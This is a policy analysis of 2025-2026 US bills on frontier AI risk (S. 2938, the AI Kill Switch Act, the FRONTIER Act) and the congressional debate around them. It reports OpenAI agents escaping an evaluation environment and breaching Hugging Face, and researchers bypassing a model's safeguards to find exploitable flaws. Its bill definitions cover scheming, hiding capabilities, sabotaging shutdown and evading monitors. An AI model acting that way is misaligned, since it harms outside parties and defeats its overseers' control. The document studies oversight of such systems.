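Hawley's July 2025 vote against the ban on state AI laws is weak evidence of his position, because nearly every senator voted the same way. The bill he introduced with Blumenthal that September is better evidence.

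### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in Romney's bill. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

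Developers of these systems would have to take part in the program and give the secretary, on request, any material needed to run it. This could include the system's code, its training data, details of how it was built, and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both, and releasing it as open source would count as deployment. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Romney's bill had capped fines at $1 million a day.

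The program would run classified tests, with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition of such an incident includes:

- loss of control
- "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people running it, for example by hiding what it can do
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn the system into a weapon
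- a threat to critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets

The definition of loss of control is very broad, covering a system that subverts its own shutdown or pursues goals its operators never intended, but also one that merely "deviates from rules" they set, which chatbots often do. Because the definition only determines what the program measures, the likely drawback is a lot of trivial data. Its breadth would be a serious flaw if each incident brought a penalty.

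The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work by itself for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The program would help Congress judge whether AI might reach that point or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have to draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization", which went much further than any of the Romney group's proposals.

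The bill does not name China. Its term "foreign adversary" refers to a Commerce Department list that includes China, but the bill mentions such countries only as possible misusers of American AI. It has no export controls, and it mentions "economic competitiveness" once, in a list of things that AI could help or harm.

The senators promoted the bill in much milder terms. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025), Hawley said that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI", and Blumenthal complained that companies were rushing unsafe products to market. Neither statement mentioned superintelligence or loss of control, although the bill itself addressed existential risk.

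### The framework and the bill compared

| Subject | Framework, September 2023 | S. 2938, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Systems above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations |
| Overseer | A new independent body | The Energy Department |
| Condition for release | A license | Taking part in the program and handing over material on request |
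| Lawsuits by victims | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Defined and tested for |
| China | Export controls and sanctions | Not named; tests cover weaponization by adversaries |
| Jobs | The overseer reports on employment | Harm to labor markets counts as an incident |
| Consumers and children | Disclosure, human review, limits on AI for children | No specific rules |

The bill drops licensing as an immediate requirement but keeps it as an option. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, certification and the monitoring of computing hardware. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

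Liability moved into a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Democrat Dick Durbin of Illinois the day after he introduced S. 2938. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue when a developer's carelessness harms them. Dividing the framework meant that each part could pass without the others. But under S. 2938 alone, the government would collect a great deal of information about dangerous systems without anyone having a clear power to stop them.

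### Would the bill give Washington a veto?

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that both bills would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of maintaining American dominance in AI, and that fears of AI taking jobs in the near future were overblown. It quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

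Reason also wrote that developers would need the Energy Department's approval before deployment, but S. 2938 doesn't require it. A developer that takes part and hands over what the department requests may release its model, even if the model does badly in the tests. Romney's bill, by contrast, included a veto. Ball's worry makes more sense as a prediction about delay, because S. 2938 sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't define what taking part involves. A hostile or understaffed department could hold up a release for months by asking for more material. Romney's bill limited each review to 90 days.

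The bill also creates a security risk, because giving the government a model's weights means there is one more copy that a foreign spy could steal. The bill sets no standards for protecting that copy, which is strange given how worried the senators are about adversaries.

Safety advocates were much happier with the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post giving its author's own views, called it "an exciting step". MIRI had complained that Romney's framework covered only misuse by people, but S. 2938 covers scheming and loss of control. The post praised the government's right to see inside a system before release, and took the bill's mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators were serious about superintelligence.

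It also found two gaps. The bill doesn't require a plan to prevent superintelligence in other countries, which would probably take international agreements. The bill also doesn't require disclosure before a company starts training a system or uses it internally, though a superintelligent system could be dangerous before any customer saw it. The second criticism is slightly too harsh, since the bill defines a developer to include anyone taking steps to begin a training run, so the secretary could arguably ask for material that early. But the secretary would have to know about the training run first, and nothing in the bill requires the company to announce it.

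The bill also conflicted with White House policy. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted it with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which emphasized innovation and removing barriers. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz.

### The warnings of September 2026

Almost a year later, in early September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the bill. In the letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what such systems could do. They also wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

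President Trump disagreed. On September 14 he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and added that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. In another post he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a recess that ran past Election Day. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium on development would mean "we will lose our edge to China". His argument about competition did not address Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which contains no moratorium.

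Hawley avoided a direct fight with the president. He told reporters it was good that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he would like to "put a little more process around it". That description understates a bill with a minimum fine of $1 million a day, but it was probably the only way to present the bill to Republicans that month.

Meanwhile, more powerful senators were negotiating the draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Stan identifies them as Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would also have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Companies could have challenged a block in federal court. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with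 government experts.

Cruz's presence is striking because sixteen months earlier he had called "standards" a code word for regulation. Now he was discussing limits on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, the same dangers Romney's group had picked. These risks fit the national-security framing more easily than loss of control does.

The talks stalled within weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Democrat Mark Warner of Virginia also tried to move an AI safety bill, but a Republican objection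 blocked it, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1.

### Hawley's hearing on rogue agents

On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. The hearing was held largely because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

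Hawley returned to the idea he had raised with Altman in May 2023, that people should be able to sue. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he planned a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to companies and users whose agents break them.

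Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, pointed out a difficulty with the criminal part. Hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability for developers, under which a victim wouldn't have to prove that the company was at fault. This would go further than Hawley's plan, which covers only recklessness.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, told the senators about a larger danger. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gave even odds that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028, leaving people to rely on AI-written explanations of what was going on. A right to sue wouldn't help much against that, but the testing program in S. 2938 might, since its oversight plan has to cover automated AI development. Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support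 for the bill.

Most Republicans on the panel talked about China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Joni Ernst of Iowa said America must not fall behind. The day before, Trump and Johnson had met AI executives at the White House, where the companies signed safety commitments that the president called "morally binding". The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey, said Congress needed to make sure such promises weren't "empty declarations". Blumenthal had made the same complaint in July 2023 about the voluntary commitments that President Biden had just obtained.

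Hawley was in the minority among Republicans on the panel he chaired. S. 2938 will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

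## Lieu and Obernolte: from the House task force to frontier AI bills

On July 23, 2026, two Californians in the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, each introduced a bill that would let the federal government shut down a dangerous AI model. Lieu's bill does little else, while Obernolte's would also make developers publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and report accidents, and would stop states from adding similar rules. Neither bill mentions China. Unlike most Republicans on Hawley's Senate panel, Obernolte shared Hawley's willingness to put legal duties on AI developers.

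### The task force and the question of state laws

In the previous Congress, Obernolte chaired and Lieu co-chaired a bipartisan, 24-member House task force on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The task force reported in December 2024 but had no power to make law. When members turned to legislation, one of the hardest questions was whether federal rules should replace state ones.

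In December 2025 Lieu said that federal AI rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". When President Trump issued an executive order to restrict state AI regulation that month, Lieu's office replied that "only Congress can establish" a national framework that preempts state laws. In November 2026 he asked companies whether they would rather have the federal government or 50 states write the rules. Supporters of light regulation often complain about 50 sets of rules, and Lieu used this complaint to persuade companies to accept federal ones. He also said he would reject a bill that barred states from going further than federal standards.

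Obernolte went further toward preemption. On June 4, 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have banned states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and it drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The Senate had struck a ban on state AI laws from a bill eleven months earlier. Roll Call reported that preemption had already brought Trahan significant pushback.

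The draft's supporters talked about competition as well as risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that the draft would protect Americans from "emerging risks" and ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. Trahan first cited threats to security, safety and jobs, then promised to deal with them "without smothering American innovation".

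The draft combined preemption with federal rules for the largest models. IAPP's *A view from DC* found these rules remarkably similar to those in three state frameworks, with duties to disclose information and report incidents. The draft also greatly expanded an Illinois bill's requirement for independent audits. Obernolte was proposing to apply state-written rules nationally and stop states from adding to them, whereas Cruz's moratorium would have displaced state rules without replacing them with comparable federal ones.

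### Two emergencies in the summer of 2026

Before the two bills appeared, the government had already forced frontier models offline without a law written for the purpose. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The company said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards so that it would find software security flaws and show how to exploit them. The department lifted the controls within about three weeks.

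The other emergency began in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation of their hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

Lieu and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited the breach when they announced their bill two days later. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted that their posted draft is dated July 13. That means the breach did not prompt the bill, though it did make the bill easier to explain.

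### The AI Kill Switch Act

The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, applies to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whereas only Congress could have changed the threshold in Romney's bill.

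Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work that depends on it to an older version. It would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

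The bill defines a "covered incident" as any of four events that happen outside testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

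A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determined that an incident had occurred, he or she could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, and the department would check that it had obeyed. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

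Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

The danger that Lieu's bill addresses is almost entirely the AI system's own behavior. Unlike Romney's bill, it covers loss of control even if nobody has been hurt.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company, since it sells access to its GPT models and earns far more than $500 million from them. It is much less clear whether the breach would be a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast noted that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders, whereas the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

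The first difficulty can probably be overcome. The bill applies only to companies that offer a covered system to others, but it defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing behind it. A company that qualifies because of one product may therefore also be responsible for its unreleased models, if they cost enough. The attacking agent also combined the unreleased model with one of OpenAI's GPT models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

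The agents' conduct looks most like a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI wanted them to practice hacking, but presumably not on a real company that had not agreed to take part.

The remaining question is whether the exclusion for tests applies. Under the bill, red-teaming must take place "in a controlled environment", so the department could argue that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define or expressly tie to a controlled environment. The company has said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation".

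The department's reading makes more sense. The exclusion presumably exists so that developers can provoke bad behavior safely, and an attack on an outside company isn't safe. But OpenAI's reading is plausible enough to cause trouble in an emergency, when the department would need to act quickly. The sponsors could fix the problem by limiting the exclusion to behavior that stays inside the test environment. The draft may lack this limit because it is dated July 13, before the public knew that a model had escaped from a test and attacked another company.

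### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, turns one part of their June draft into legislation. The name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Four other members, two from each party, sponsored the bill with them, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model, including any assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have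 24 hours to inform law enforcement.

A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance. It would have to send Commerce a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it used internally. This would fill much of the gap on internal use that MIRI's post found in S. 2938.

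The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by Commerce. The verifier would judge whether a company's plan was good enough, whereas an ordinary auditor checks whether the company followed it. The verifier would report at least every six months. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can reliably measure either for a frontier model, so much would depend on which organizations got licenses.

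In 2023, Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licenses for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would instead require licenses for the auditors, and would let a developer release a model without government permission unless Commerce issued an emergency order against it.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

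| Subject | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Ground for an order | A covered incident has occurred | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
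| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if willful |
| Audits | Only to check that a company obeyed an order | Yearly, with continuing review of the largest developers |
| State AI safety laws | Left in place | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports |

The FRONTIER Act would deal with the Hugging Face breach more simply. Its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control, and it exempts evaluations only when the incident is a model deceiving its developers. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours, although a company could dispute what counts as loss of control because the bill doesn't define it. An emergency order would be harder to justify, because Commerce would need to show a risk of much greater harm than the breach itself caused.

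The July bill's preemption provision is narrower than the June draft's but has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still pass laws to protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all laws on frontier safety.

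Obernolte still presented the bill partly as a way to protect American industry. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, he said that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". But the bill mainly fits the safety framing, since most of its text sets out duties for developers. Preemption is the part that draws most on the argument about competition.

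### Who should be able to switch off a model?

Lieu argued that powerful systems can "go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways, or even resist human intervention", and that the government needs the authority and a process to shut them down. Moran said that AI would and should keep advancing, but that people had to remain able to control it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. In August, Lieu said that Congress had to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

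Critics in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, worried about how officials would use such a power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined the June order against Anthropic and found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. This is a good argument for passing some law, because without one officials will keep improvising with export controls.

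In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) objected that the new proposals left it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

Lieu's bill answers the first two questions reasonably well but is weak on the third. Its definition of loss of control is about as loose as the one in S. 2938, since a system that pursues any unintended goal could meet it. Under Lieu's bill, however, meeting the definition can lead to a shutdown. The main safeguard is that the response must be proportionate. The bill doesn't set an end date for an order or say when the secretary must lift one.

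The FRONTIER Act has better procedures. A final order would need written reasons, and every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. At a hearing, the government would have to show that the evidence supported its order. But the bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a foreseeable risk that exists today could arguably qualify even if the harm were years away. Developers also couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until Commerce issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

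The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to it. Lieu's bill contains no such reference. Homeland Security could argue that it was responding to an incident that had already happened, but a company would surely contest that, and it would again be unclear which department could order the restriction.

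The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argued that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and undercut American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s device that would have let the government decrypt private communications. The comparison is imperfect, since Lieu's bill leaves the switch with the company. Still, a switch that can turn off a system hospitals or power companies depend on would attract hackers, and the bill doesn't set security standards for it.

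Stopping a model may also be difficult in practice. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines cutting off electricity as a last resort and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. Backup generators and batteries are another obstacle. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The paper criticizes current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. Lieu's requirement to maintain a working shutdown capability partly addresses this criticism, but it would be little use against a model that had copied itself to computers its developer didn't control.

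### A federal floor and a leadership post

Lieu and Obernolte agreed that Congress needed to act soon. On September 16, 2026, two days after President Trump's "hoax" post, both signed a letter to House leaders that called the recent incidents "warning shots" and urged Congress to respond "before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Obernolte was asking for legislation that his own party's speaker, Mike Johnson, was in no hurry to pass.

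They disagreed on state laws until Democrats won the House in the November elections. On November 19, Trahan published a new outline that would preempt weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". This would remove most of what the FRONTIER Act offered to opponents of a patchwork of state laws, such as Houchin, because California or New York could again set stricter rules than the federal government. It would also bring the proposal close to Lieu's position. Trahan had not published bill text by the end of the month, and an outline from one sponsor doesn't show that Obernolte has agreed to it.

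House Democrats had elected Lieu caucus chair by acclamation the day before. It is the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, and he will be the first Asian American to hold it. He still wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress, but at the end of November the bill was in the Homeland Security Committee. He was also drafting what he called "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", which would set its own federal floor.
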